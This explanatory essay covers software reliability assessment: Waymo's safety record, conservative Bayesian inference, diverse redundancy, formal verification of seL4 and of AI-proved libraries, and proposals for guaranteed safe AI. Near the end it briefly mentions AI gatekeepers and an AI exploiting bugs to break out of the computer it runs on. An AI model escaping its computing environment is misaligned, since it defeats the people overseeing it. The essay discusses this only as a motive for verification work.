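It takes even more driving to show that the cars are *better* than people. RAND estimated 5 billion miles for a 20 per cent improvement. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this estimate, like similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, relies on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which come directly from the zero-failure formula.

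A single company has now almost covered that distance. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It compares its record with that of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Difference from human drivers | Fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | −95% | 55 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | −82% | 357 |
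| Any reported injury | −82% | 841 |

The first row implies that the cars had about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Luck could have played a part in so small a count, but if the expected number for the cars had been eight or more, the chance of three or fewer crashes would have been less than 5 per cent. Even with eight, the reduction would be 86 per cent. This is strong evidence that the cars have had far fewer serious crashes than people driving in the same places.

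Waymo chose the method, but it used crash reports that American law requires, and other researchers can repeat the calculation. An independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, covers about 50 million miles and finds 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. For crashes of all kinds, it finds 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

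RAND was right that deaths are too rare to settle the question quickly. Serious injuries are more common, and the difference between Waymo and human drivers turned out to be large, so far fewer than 5 billion miles were enough to detect it.

The record shows much less about deaths alone. Waymo's comparison counts them together with serious injuries. If none of the three serious crashes was fatal, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of fatal crashes is 1.1 per 100 million miles, just above RAND's benchmark. If all three were fatal, it is 2.9. Either way, the miles alone do not show that Waymo's cars kill less often than the average American driver. That average may also be the wrong comparison, since Waymo advises against using national figures for city streets.

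The number of deaths in a safety record depends on which crashes are counted. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported that in August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man, who was then thrown against a Waymo in the opposite lane and died. Dallas was not one of the five areas in the comparison. If it had been, Waymo's method would probably have included the crash, because it counts crashes in which something touches the car, regardless of fault. An engineer who wants to know how often the driving software fails might leave it out. Counting one death raises the distance needed to match RAND's benchmark from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

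The results also apply only to the conditions in which the cars drove. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and the five areas get little snow. The cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo is preparing to carry passengers in Denver and London, and is putting its system into a new model of car.

Waymo also released new software over those miles, so no single version drove all of them. The record is good evidence that Waymo can make safe versions, but weaker evidence that the next one will be safe. Suppose an update introduced a fault that killed someone once every 50 million miles. The rate of serious crashes would still be about 86 per cent below the human benchmark, but the death rate would be at least 2 per 100 million miles, nearly twice the national average.

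## Can other evidence stand in for tests that would take too long?

By the time a critical program reaches its final tests, engineers have usually reviewed its design, analysed its code and perhaps proved parts of it correct. The rule of three doesn't use any of this evidence. An assessor can include it by using Bayes' theorem, but only with a full prior, meaning a credence for every possible range of the pfd, which few people can state honestly. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) point out that the people who judge probabilities well, such as weather forecasters and bookmakers, make predictions every day and soon learn how each one turned out. Software experts see few comparable products and rarely learn the true pfd of any of them.

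In *conservative Bayesian inference*, an assessor has to state only the few beliefs she can defend. Many priors fit those beliefs, and she uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion given the test results.

### A worked example

Suppose an assessor assigns a probability of 0.9 that a program is perfect, but makes no claim about how often it would fail if it had a fault. The program then handles 1,000 independent demands without failure. How likely is it to fail on the next one?

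Her remaining credence of 0.1 could be spread in any way over the possible pfds above zero. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that the worst prior puts all of it on a single value, q. A spread-out prior is like a mixture of better and worse faulty programs. Testing tends to eliminate the worse ones, so those that pass are better on average than the original mixture. If all the faulty programs have the same pfd, those that pass are no better than those that fail.

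By Bayes' theorem, her credence in a failure on the next demand is then

0.1 · q(1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰ / [0.9 + 0.1 · (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰].

All that remains is to find the worst q:

| pfd if the program is faulty (q) | Chance that a faulty program passes all 1,000 tests | Credence in a failure on the next demand |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.00004 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻³ | 0.37 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.90 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.99 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

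The worst value is just above 10⁻³, and it gives about 4 × 10⁻⁵. A fault that causes failures much more often would almost certainly have shown up in the tests, and one that causes them much less often adds little risk.

An observer who starts with all pfds equally likely gets 1/1,002, or about 10⁻³, from the same tests, and would need roughly 25,000 failure-free demands to reach 4 × 10⁻⁵. The 0.9 probability of perfection therefore replaces about 24,000 tests, so the result depends heavily on whether 0.9 is justified. With a probability of 0.5 the worst case is 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, and with 0.1 it is 1.1 × 10⁻³, slightly worse than the observer's figure.

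An assessor can easily choose a prior that looks cautious but isn't. Suppose she keeps her 0.9 credence that the program is perfect but spreads the other 0.1 evenly over all pfds from 0 to 1. This seems pessimistic because it implies that a faulty program would fail on half of all demands on average. But a program that bad would almost never pass 1,000 tests, so once the program passes them, she is nearly certain that it is perfect. Her credence in a failure on the next demand falls to 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, about 350 times lower than the worst case. Strigini and Povyakalo call the caution of such a prior "deceptive".

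The worst prior also depends on what the assessor wants to claim. If she is assessing whether the program will survive another 1,000 demands, the worst q is about 0.0007 instead of 0.001, and the chance of survival is at least 97 per cent. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) show how to find the worst prior for any number of stated beliefs and for records that include failures. They stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim, so an assessor who changes the claim must find the worst prior again.

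### Why belief in perfection helps so much

The partial prior doesn't have to involve perfection. The target for Sizewell B's software protection system was originally 10⁻⁴, and became 10⁻³ after the experts could not agree that the evidence supported the stricter figure. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that people seemed to reason roughly that, since they were fairly confident of 10⁻⁴, they could safely treat 10⁻³ as certain.

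An assessor can use her confidence in a strict bound on the probability of failure on demand (pfd) to support a looser bound, provided her doubt is small enough. Suppose she assigns probability x to the pfd not being below y. In the worst case, the program always fails if her doubt is right, and has a pfd of exactly y otherwise. Her probability of a failure on the next demand is then x + y − xy, which can't be smaller than x. To support a failure probability of 10⁻³ with a belief that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴, she would have to be 99.91 per cent confident in that belief.

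A few tests greatly reduce this worst case, because a program that always fails can't pass even one. If she starts 99 per cent confident that the pfd is below 0.0005, then 50 failure-free demands reduce the worst case from 0.0105 to 0.00057. But the worst case never falls below 0.0005, however many tests the program passes, because she has never said that the pfd might be any lower.

She could avoid this floor by stating a credence that the pfd is below some much smaller number, but people are very bad at judging such small probabilities. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues think an expert would be more comfortable saying that a program is so simple, and so thoroughly verified, that its developers may have got it completely right. Any credence above zero that the program is perfect removes the floor, so with enough successes the worst case gets as close to zero as she likes.

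### Where could the 0.9 come from?

A track record is one possible source of evidence. If an organisation has used the same process to write a series of similar programs, and all of them turned out to be free of faults, the next one probably will be too. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, it would take 29 fault-free programs in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 90 per cent of the programs the process produces are free of faults. Few organisations have written that many similar safety-critical programs and followed them all through long service.

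No one can know that the earlier programs were perfect, only that they ran for a long time without a failure. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest replacing the credence in a pfd of zero with one in a pfd very close to zero. This hardly changes the conclusions, as long as the predictions don't extend too far into the future.

Another source of evidence is the known effectiveness of verification. Suppose that programs of a certain kind contain two faults on average before verification, that the number of faults follows a Poisson distribution, and that verification removes each fault with probability 0.95. An average of 0.1 faults will then remain, and the chance that none remain is e^−0.1, or about 0.90. For a very simple program, or one with a mathematical proof of its critical properties, the figures could be much better.

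But hardly anyone collects the data for either calculation. Strigini and Povyakalo complain that nobody has systematically recorded the pfds of similar software, and admit that their method relies on evidence about development methods that "is not widely available". They expect it to be most useful, for now, to companies that keep good records. Rushby and colleagues wanted to fill the gap by asking certifiers how many out of 100 approved systems might ever fail because of a particular kind of flaw, and by counting how many systems in service had never failed that way. They conceded that both approaches have weaknesses.

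Even airliners' unusually good record is hard to interpret. *The Challenge of High-Assurance Software* (Rushby, 2013) shows that a program's failure rate is at most the probability that the program is imperfect, multiplied by the failure rate of an imperfect program. A rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour could mean that the development standard leaves only one program in ten million with a dangerous fault. It could equally mean that one program in 10,000 has such a fault and that flight testing keeps the failure rate of those programs below 10⁻³. Rushby says he doesn't know which is true.

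For a large program, a figure of 0.9 is usually a guess. Conservative Bayesian inference prevents the assessor from adding further assumptions without noticing, but it doesn't improve the guess.

### Driverless cars

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to RAND's figure of 275 million miles. It considers a company that aims to make its cars a hundred times safer than human drivers. If an assessor is 90 per cent confident before any road tests that the company has succeeded, she needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. If she starts only 10 per cent confident, she needs 476 million miles, which is more than RAND's figure.

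The difference comes from the assessors' starting odds. A credence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, and a credence of 0.95 means 19 to 1, so the first assessor's test only has to roughly double her odds. She already had most of her final confidence before the cars were driven. The doubtful assessor's test has to multiply her odds by 171.

She would therefore need very good reasons for it, and perfection can't be one of them. The core of a driverless car is a learned model, and engineers have no established way to prove that such a model drives correctly. Models of this kind also fail on the road. So Zhao and colleagues assume only that the death rate may be very low. They also set a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, since a tyre can burst at speed even if the software is flawless.

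In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing the prior on simpler safety subsystems, which might only bring the car to a safe stop and which engineers could verify by conventional methods. But in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini object that dangerous situations can be hard to detect and harder to resolve. How well a monitor works also depends on the mistakes of the particular car it monitors, so its record in one car is weak evidence of how well it will work in another.

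Poor records can also make a cautious calculation unreliable. A monitor that decides whether to override the car's driving can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a real danger. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that when logs count failures without separating the two kinds, even assessors who try to use them conservatively can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

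### Starting with a small fleet

Developers usually put a few vehicles on the road first and add more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini call this *confidence bootstrapping* and use conservative Bayesian inference to work out how fast the fleet may grow. They ask how much more driving the record so far can justify, rather than whether the vehicles will be safe forever.

How much future driving an operator can be confident about depends on the probability of perfection. Suppose she wants to be 95 per cent confident that the design will cause no accidents. With a probability of perfection of 0.82, she can have that confidence for as much future driving as the fleet has already done. With 0.92, she can have it for five times as much. For a hundred times as much, she needs about 0.95, and at that point the fleet's record adds almost nothing to her confidence.

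In the 0.92 case, a record without accidents justifies driving until the total distance is six times what it is now. If the fleet stays the same size, two months without an accident justify another ten. If vehicles join at a steady rate, the total distance grows with the square of the time since the start, so that time can grow by a factor of √6, or about 2.45. A year without an accident then justifies a little under a year and a half more.

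Suddenly expanding a fleet uses up the allowance faster. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles run for two years, then a factory starts adding ten a month, and the period covered by the record drops to ten months. If the factory adds only three a month for the first year, the period never falls below about fifteen months.

By the survival equation, these repeated 5 per cent risks add up to at most 8 per cent over the vehicles' whole life if the probability of perfection really is 0.92. If 0.92 is too high, the early passengers bear the extra risk.

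The calculation suits a driverless crane in a factory better than a car on public roads, because Bishop and colleagues don't expect anyone to have much confidence that such a car is perfect. For cars, they suggest using confidence in a low accident rate instead, over short periods. An operator might be 80 per cent confident that accidents happen at most once in 100 million kilometres. At that rate, a car has at most a 1 per cent chance of an accident in its first million kilometres, so treating it as perfect makes little difference. The approximation fails over longer distances. If the operator accepts a 10 per cent risk, a month of driving one car justifies a month of driving three.

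Rushby and colleagues think aviation already works this way, although its rules don't say so. A new airliner may make about a thousand test flights before certification, while aircraft of its type may eventually make 100 million flights or more. The test flights can't support a prediction that far ahead, but they may support one for the first six months of a small fleet when combined with a high probability of perfection. Those six months of flying then support a prediction for the next, larger step.

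### Two programs instead of one

Engineers can also reduce testing by building two systems, only one of which has to work. If each has a pfd of 10⁻³ and they fail independently, both fail on one demand in a million. Testing each to 10⁻³ is feasible, whereas testing a single system to 10⁻⁶ would take about three million demands.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, without working together. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more inputs. Six versions never failed, 17 failed on fewer than one input in a thousand, and four failed more often. Two or more versions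 failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 126 expected if the failures had been independent.

Programs written separately can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder to handle and different people get them wrong. Suppose that 1 per cent of demands are difficult, and that any program has a 10 per cent chance of failing on a difficult demand and never fails on an easy one. Each program then has an average pfd of 10⁻³. Two programs fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ of all demands, which is a tenth of the rate for one program but a hundred times the 10⁻⁶ that independence would predict.

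Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, note that majority voting among three versions still showed considerable benefits on average in the experiment. Airbus has used separately developed flight-control programs for decades, apparently without a critical failure in the parts that have this protection. The spike-rejection software in the A330 accident of 2008 had no such protection. But an assessor can't infer from an average benefit how often two particular programs will fail together. She would have to test them as a pair, which takes as long as testing a single system to the same target.

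### When one of the two may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way around this problem for paired systems like those at Sizewell B, where either system can shut down the reactor. The software in one has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody would claim that it is perfect, but the hard-wired backup is much simpler.

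Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let pA be the pfd of A, and let pB be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it has a design fault that would make it fail on at least one demand. The pair fails only if A and B both fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB.

If pA is 10⁻³ and pB is 0.01, the pair's pfd is at most 10⁻⁵.

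The probabilities can be multiplied here because imperfection is a property of B as a whole. A demand that A fails on is probably difficult, so B is more likely to fail on it too if B has a fault, but the difficulty doesn't make B more likely to have a fault. The inequality accounts for difficult demands by assuming that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

We can treat pB as a chance, rather than someone's degree of belief, only if we imagine B as a random choice from all the systems that the same development process might have produced. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) distinguishes this chance from an assessor's confidence in the one system that was built.

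In practice the assessor knows neither pA nor pB, and her beliefs about them may be connected. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the developers understood the reactor well or badly. If well, pA is 10⁻⁴ and pB is 0.01; if badly, pA is 10⁻² and pB is 0.5. Her average values are about 0.005 and 0.26, and their product is 0.0013. But the probability she assigns to both systems failing should be the average of the two products, 0.0025, which is nearly twice as high.

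Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a credence C that something common to both systems is wrong, such as the safety requirements. They assume that both will then fail for certain. If C accounts for every connection between her beliefs, the bound becomes roughly

C + PA × PB,

where PA and PB are her average values for pA and pB. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, in line with the limits that British nuclear assessors place on such claims. With PA at 10⁻³ and PB at 0.01, the result is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Making B ten times more trustworthy would only reduce this to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, because doubt about what the systems share would then account for nearly all of it.

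The bound covers only failures to act that are caused by design faults, not by hardware breakdowns. A second system that can shut down a reactor can also shut it down needlessly, and that risk needs a separate calculation. The two systems must also share almost no machinery, because a fault in the part that connects them can make both fail.

Rushby describes how this happened on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two computers managed its fuel, each with a backup and a partner that checked it. Both reported faults, and the selection logic gave control to the one it rated healthier, which could not send any output. The backups stayed off because the computers had not both been declared failed. Two engines lost power before the crew discovered that some tanks were nearly empty. The plane landed in Amsterdam.

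## Can a proof bring the probability of failure to zero?

A mathematical proof is the best evidence that a program is perfect. Suppose a shutdown system reads three temperature sensors, each as a 16-bit number, and must shut down the reactor exactly when at least two readings are 40,000 or more. The program sorts the readings and shuts down the reactor if the middle one is at least 40,000. Testing every combination would take thousands of years, but a proof takes a few lines. If at least two readings are 40,000 or more, at most one is lower, so the middle reading is at least 40,000 and the program shuts down the reactor. Otherwise, at least two readings are below 40,000, so the middle one is too, and the program leaves the reactor on. The proof covers every combination, provided that the sorting code is correct, which needs its own proof.

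*Formal verification* means proving such statements in formal logic. It requires a specification and a *model*, an exact description of how the program and the machine under it behave. A *proof checker*, itself a program, then confirms that every step follows from the ones before. A successful proof establishes that the program, as modelled, meets the specification on every input the model covers, so its pfd in the model is exactly zero. This is true of the real system only if the model matches the real machine and the specification matches what the users need.

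A proof can come from an unreliable source as long as the program that checks it is correct, and that program can be small. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it hardly matters if a language model writes a nonsensical proof, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again.

### What seL4's proofs leave out

The best-known verified program is seL4, a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. In 2009, its developers proved that the C code meets its specification. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the proofs, announced in August that it had completed the security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors, the kind in most phones. These proofs show that a program running on seL4 cannot interfere with another program or obtain its data without permission.

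seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers have not proved. About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm and 1,200 lines that start the kernel have only had careful manual review. The proofs also assume that the hardware works as its makers describe. Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor, and a faulty driver for one of them could overwrite the kernel, so those drivers need verification too. The proof about secrets ignores timing, so it doesn't rule out one program learning something about another from how long an operation takes.

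A subtler gap concerns how the kernel accesses its own memory. The developers worked out by hand which conditions make their model of memory valid, then proved that the kernel meets them. The checker can't detect a missing condition, and the developers write that "you have to trust us" on this point.

Some gaps have since closed. The 2009 proof covered only the C code, so the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, could have introduced a fault. On some processors, an automatic tool now proves that the compiled kernel matches the C code, which removes the need to trust the compiler. The developers think the remaining gaps in the low-level code could also be closed in principle.

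They are much less worried about the logic and the proof checker, because inconsistent axioms would undermine all of mathematics and checking a proof is easy for a computer. They advise anyone who doubts the proof to worry about the hardware and the unverified code instead. They also say some assumptions about the physical world will always remain. If a cosmic ray changes a bit in memory, as may have happened on the JetBlue A320, the proof no longer applies.

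### Bugs in verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages, for example to keep copies of the same data. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to users.

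Eleven bugs were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None came from errors in the proofs themselves. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, explains that a specification can be too weak, for example by leaving out whether a server may carry out the same request twice. A proof based on that specification would be valid even if a customer's payment went through twice.

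The bugs also clustered in a small part of the code that the proofs relied on. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool to test that part, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Testers of a verified system can therefore concentrate on a few thousand lines instead of the whole program.

Later cases have followed the same pattern. A programmer who blogs as kirancodes had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, attack a compression library written in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. Over about 19 hours, Claude ran the library nearly 106 million times on unusual inputs. The worst bug it found was in Lean's runtime, the code every Lean program needs to run. A flaw in the runtime can make a program write outside its allotted memory even if the proofs about the program are correct.

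The Ethereum Foundation describes a similar problem with SP1 Hypercube, software that produces cryptographic evidence that a computation was done correctly. Formal verification had established strong security properties for parts of it. The developers already knew about some limits, but reviewers later found gaps that nobody had listed.

A wrong specification is harder to find because no tool can compare it with what people want. For example, someone might require a sorting program's output to be in order but forget to require that it contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that specification. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a set of problems for testing how well AI writes verified code. They judged the reference specification to be arguably wrong in 80 of the 161 problems,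 although CLEVER's creators had accepted every one. People would presumably take more care when specifying software for a reactor, but they would also have far more to specify.

### From one kernel to 123 libraries

For most software, proofs used to take too much work. The proof for seL4 took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are code that other programs use. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal verification company, in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

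Claude started from *fuzz tests*, which run a program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs and watch for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs these tests on open-source software. Each test calls a library through a particular entry point. For 239 entry points, Claude proved that the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

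This is worth much more for security than the rule of three. An attacker searches for the one input that causes a crash, so a bound based on how often such inputs turn up by chance offers little protection. A proof covers every input, however rare. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs in the libraries that fuzz testing had missed, including one in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Where Claude had to change the code, the proof applies to the repaired version, so users are protected only once they install it.

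In Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, the proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions was about 600,000 lines long, or more than 30 lines per instruction. No one could read all this, but a program called Rocq checked it.

The proofs don't rule out wrong answers, because a library that decodes an image incorrectly but exits normally still meets the specification. They also don't cover larger inputs, other entry points, programs that run several threads at once, or libraries that a program loads while it is running. They apply only to code compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few servers or phones use. Compiling the same source code for another processor produces different instructions, which would need their own proof.

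In two cases, Claude proved more than the absence of crashes. It showed that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard for its format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python programming language, with a proof that it matches a formal description of how Python behaves. The proof can't rule out errors in the description itself, which only testing could check. Claude's interpreter and the standard one each ran more than 1.7 million random programs. They agreed on 99.95 per cent, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases.

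Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google (2026) proved something closer to what users care about. In *AlphaProof Code*, they verified security properties of the code behind Signal, the encrypted messaging app. One of these is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read old messages. The proofs apply to the unmodified machine code for 64-bit Arm processors. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rely on about 26,000 lines describing the processor and the properties. People only have to trust those 26,000 lines, but that is still a lot to check for mistakes.

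Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but complains that people mean many different things when they call software "formally verified". The label can refer to Signal's secrecy or only to the fact that a library never crashes. A buyer needs to know which property was proved and under what assumptions.

### Proving most of it and sampling the rest

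Often a proof succeeds for most inputs but cannot be completed for the others. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (September 2026), Ray and Thakkar combine partial proofs with random testing to bound the pfd. They also published a tool called DiSE.

Their example is a safety monitor that takes a whole number as input. Small numbers are much more common than large ones, and an input is below 50 with probability 0.9943. For those inputs the monitor always returns "safe", which is correct. For inputs of 50 or more, it checks a complicated condition and may give a wrong answer.

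DiSE first runs the program on a small random sample, in which nearly all the inputs are below 50 and follow the same path through the code. It then uses a *solver*, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, to check whether any input below 50 could follow a different path. The solver proves that none can. This one call covers 99.43 per cent of the input probability, so the pfd is at most 0.57 per cent, even if the program fails on every remaining input.

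DiSE's solver can't find an answer for inputs of 50 or more. Ordinary random testing would produce such an input only about once in 175 runs, so if the user only needs to know the pfd to within 1 per cent, DiSE can stop. If the user needs it to within 0.1 per cent, DiSE tests random inputs of 50 or more, and each of these tests is worth about 175 ordinary ones.

The possible error in the result is at most

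statistical error + unresolved probability.

The unresolved probability is the total probability of the regions that DiSE has neither proved anything about nor sampled. All of it counts toward the error, because the program might fail on all of those inputs or none. Once DiSE samples a region, the region's probability contributes to the statistical error instead, which shrinks with more tests. Sampling never reduces the statistical error to exactly zero, but a proof removes the region from both the unresolved probability and the statistical error. At each step, DiSE chooses the action with the largest expected reduction in error for the computation it requires.

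An ordinary confidence bound is valid only if the tester decides in advance how many tests to run. A tester who keeps checking the result and stops as soon as it looks good enough will be wrong more often than the stated 5 per cent. Since DiSE doesn't fix the number of tests in advance, it uses slightly wider bounds that remain valid whenever it stops.

Ray and Thakkar also calculate what a partial proof would do for a target of 10⁻⁹. Let w be the probability of an input in the unproved region. If n tests inside that region all succeed, the rule of three bounds the chance of failure there at 3/n, and so bounds the pfd at 3w/n. To get this below 10⁻⁹, n must be at least 3w/10⁻⁹:

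| Probability of an input in the unproved region (w) | Failure-free tests needed there |
|---|---|
| 1 (no proof) | 3 billion |
| 0.0057 (the safety monitor) | 17 million |
| 10⁻³ | 3 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ or less | none |

Butler and Finelli ruled out testing to such targets because it would take too long. A proof that covers all but a thousandth of the input probability cuts the testing time by a factor of a thousand.

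However, the table assumes that the operational profile is known exactly, and Ray and Thakkar leave uncertainty about it to future work. That uncertainty matters most in the bottom row. To show from records alone that fewer than one input in a billion falls in the unproved region, an engineer would need about three billion recorded inputs, as many as the tests she avoided. The problem is milder in the middle rows, where a log of 3,000 inputs, none of them in the unproved region, supports a w of 0.001. But that log contains no examples of the inputs she now has to sample, so she has to get their distribution from somewhere else, such as a physical model of the plant.

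DiSE is still limited in practice. Ray and Thakkar started with 601 programs from a software verification competition but had to drop 475, many because DiSE can't handle features such as pointers or because loops ran too long. The programs came without operational profiles, so the researchers invented one. DiSE found the exact answer for 59 of the remaining 126 programs, compared with 51 for a purely symbolic method and none for plain sampling. But plain sampling usually gave narrow bounds too, and it did better than DiSE on 62 programs. Combining the two methods is most useful when failures are rare and concentrated in one region.

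DiSE also treats numbers as if they could grow without limit, so it can't prove anything about code that relies on a counter returning to zero. A counter returning to zero caused the second Yakima accident. DiSE would report such code as unresolved.

### Could anyone prove that an AI is safe?

Some researchers want similar guarantees for AI systems that act in the world. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed an approach called *guaranteed safe AI*. It needs a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects. A *verifier* then produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on probability, such as a chance of harm below one in a million. Britain's Advanced Research and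 Invention Agency set aside £59 million for a programme under Dalrymple to develop the idea. Under the plan, a "gatekeeper" would let an AI control something like a power grid only within limits that have such a guarantee.

The world model is harder to get right than the processor model used in Claude's library proofs. Chip makers publish descriptions of their processors and design their chips to follow them, but nobody designed human bodies or city traffic to follow a published description.

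Andrew Dickson made this objection in detail in 2024. He argued that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world, and that the AI dangers people fear most involve systems too complex to model faithfully. Even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. For example, proving that a machine that makes DNA to order could never make anything that causes a disease would require a model that predicts what any DNA sequence does in any human body.

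Defenders of the programme reply that a world model can be useful without being exact, because it can be cautious and allow for everything that might happen within some range. Suppose an AI drives a cart around a warehouse at up to 2 metres per second. In the model, the brakes engage within 0.2 seconds and then slow the cart by at least 3 metres per second every second. The cart travels at most 0.4 metres before braking and 2²/(2 × 3) = 0.67 metres while braking, so it always stops within 1.1 metres. This holds on every floor with enough grip to slow the cart at that rate, so nobody has to know the exact friction.

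If someone spills oil and the cart slows by only 1 metre per second every second, it needs 2.4 metres to stop, and the guarantee fails. A monitor could compare the cart's actual braking with the model and stop the cart when they differ, though it might detect the oil only after the cart has started to slide.

This reply works for the warehouse, where engineers can list what affects braking and measure it. It is much weaker for an AI that talks to millions of people or designs new molecules, because no one knows what range of effects a cautious model would have to include. A model that included every possible effect would rule out every action. The safety specification is also harder to write, because "does not manipulate anyone" is not a precise condition like "stops within 1.1 metres". Dalrymple and colleagues can answer that most engineering relies on imperfect models too, and that a guarantee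 with explicit assumptions is better than none. That is a good argument for starting with narrow systems, but broad ones remain just as hard to model.

By late 2026, proofs about software had advanced much faster than proofs about the rest of the world. In 2024, people could reasonably doubt that AI would reduce the work of writing proofs enough to matter. The proofs for Signal and the 123 libraries have largely removed that doubt for software. Such proofs can also make AI somewhat safer by removing bugs that an AI might use to break out of the computer it runs on. But they all concern programs on a modelled processor, so they don't answer Dickson's objection about the rest of the world.

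Whether a world model is accurate enough is an empirical question, so the usual limits of testing apply. If the warehouse's owner measures the grip at 3,000 randomly chosen spots and finds it sufficient at all of them, she can claim with 95 per cent confidence that at most about one spot in a thousand is too slippery. The proof guarantees that the cart will stop in time on the other spots.

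## What can be guaranteed about random systems and neural networks?

Unlike the warehouse cart in the proof, many machines contain parts that fail at random, such as a radio link that loses one message in ten. Nobody can prove that such a part will work next time, but engineers can include the randomness in the model and calculate exactly how likely the whole system is to fail. This method is called *probabilistic model checking*. The model is usually a *Markov chain*, a set of states in which the probability of each move depends only on the current state.

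Suppose a controller sends a command to close a valve. The command works with probability 0.9. Otherwise the controller enters an error state. From there it recovers and tries again with probability 0.98, or locks up for good with probability 0.02. Let f be the probability that it eventually locks up. It must first meet an error, and then it either locks up at once or returns to where it started, with the same probability f as before. So

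f = 0.1 × (0.02 + 0.98f),

which gives f = 0.002/0.902, or about 0.0022. This is a calculation, so it needs no samples and no confidence level. For larger models, a program such as PRISM solves a whole system of these equations.

If the controller never locked up after an error, f would be exactly zero. It could still keep hitting errors forever, but the probability of that is zero, like that of an endless run of heads. In practice the valve also has to close in time, and an engineer who checks only for lock-ups would miss the risk that it doesn't. If there is time for only four attempts, the probability that all four fail is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000.

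The calculation also assumes that she knows the probabilities. Write e for the probability of an error and c for the probability of locking up after one. Then

f = ec / [1 − e(1 − c)].

Suppose she knows only that e is between 0.05 and 0.15 and c between 0.01 and 0.03. Since f rises with both, it lies between 0.0005 and 0.0053, a tenfold range.

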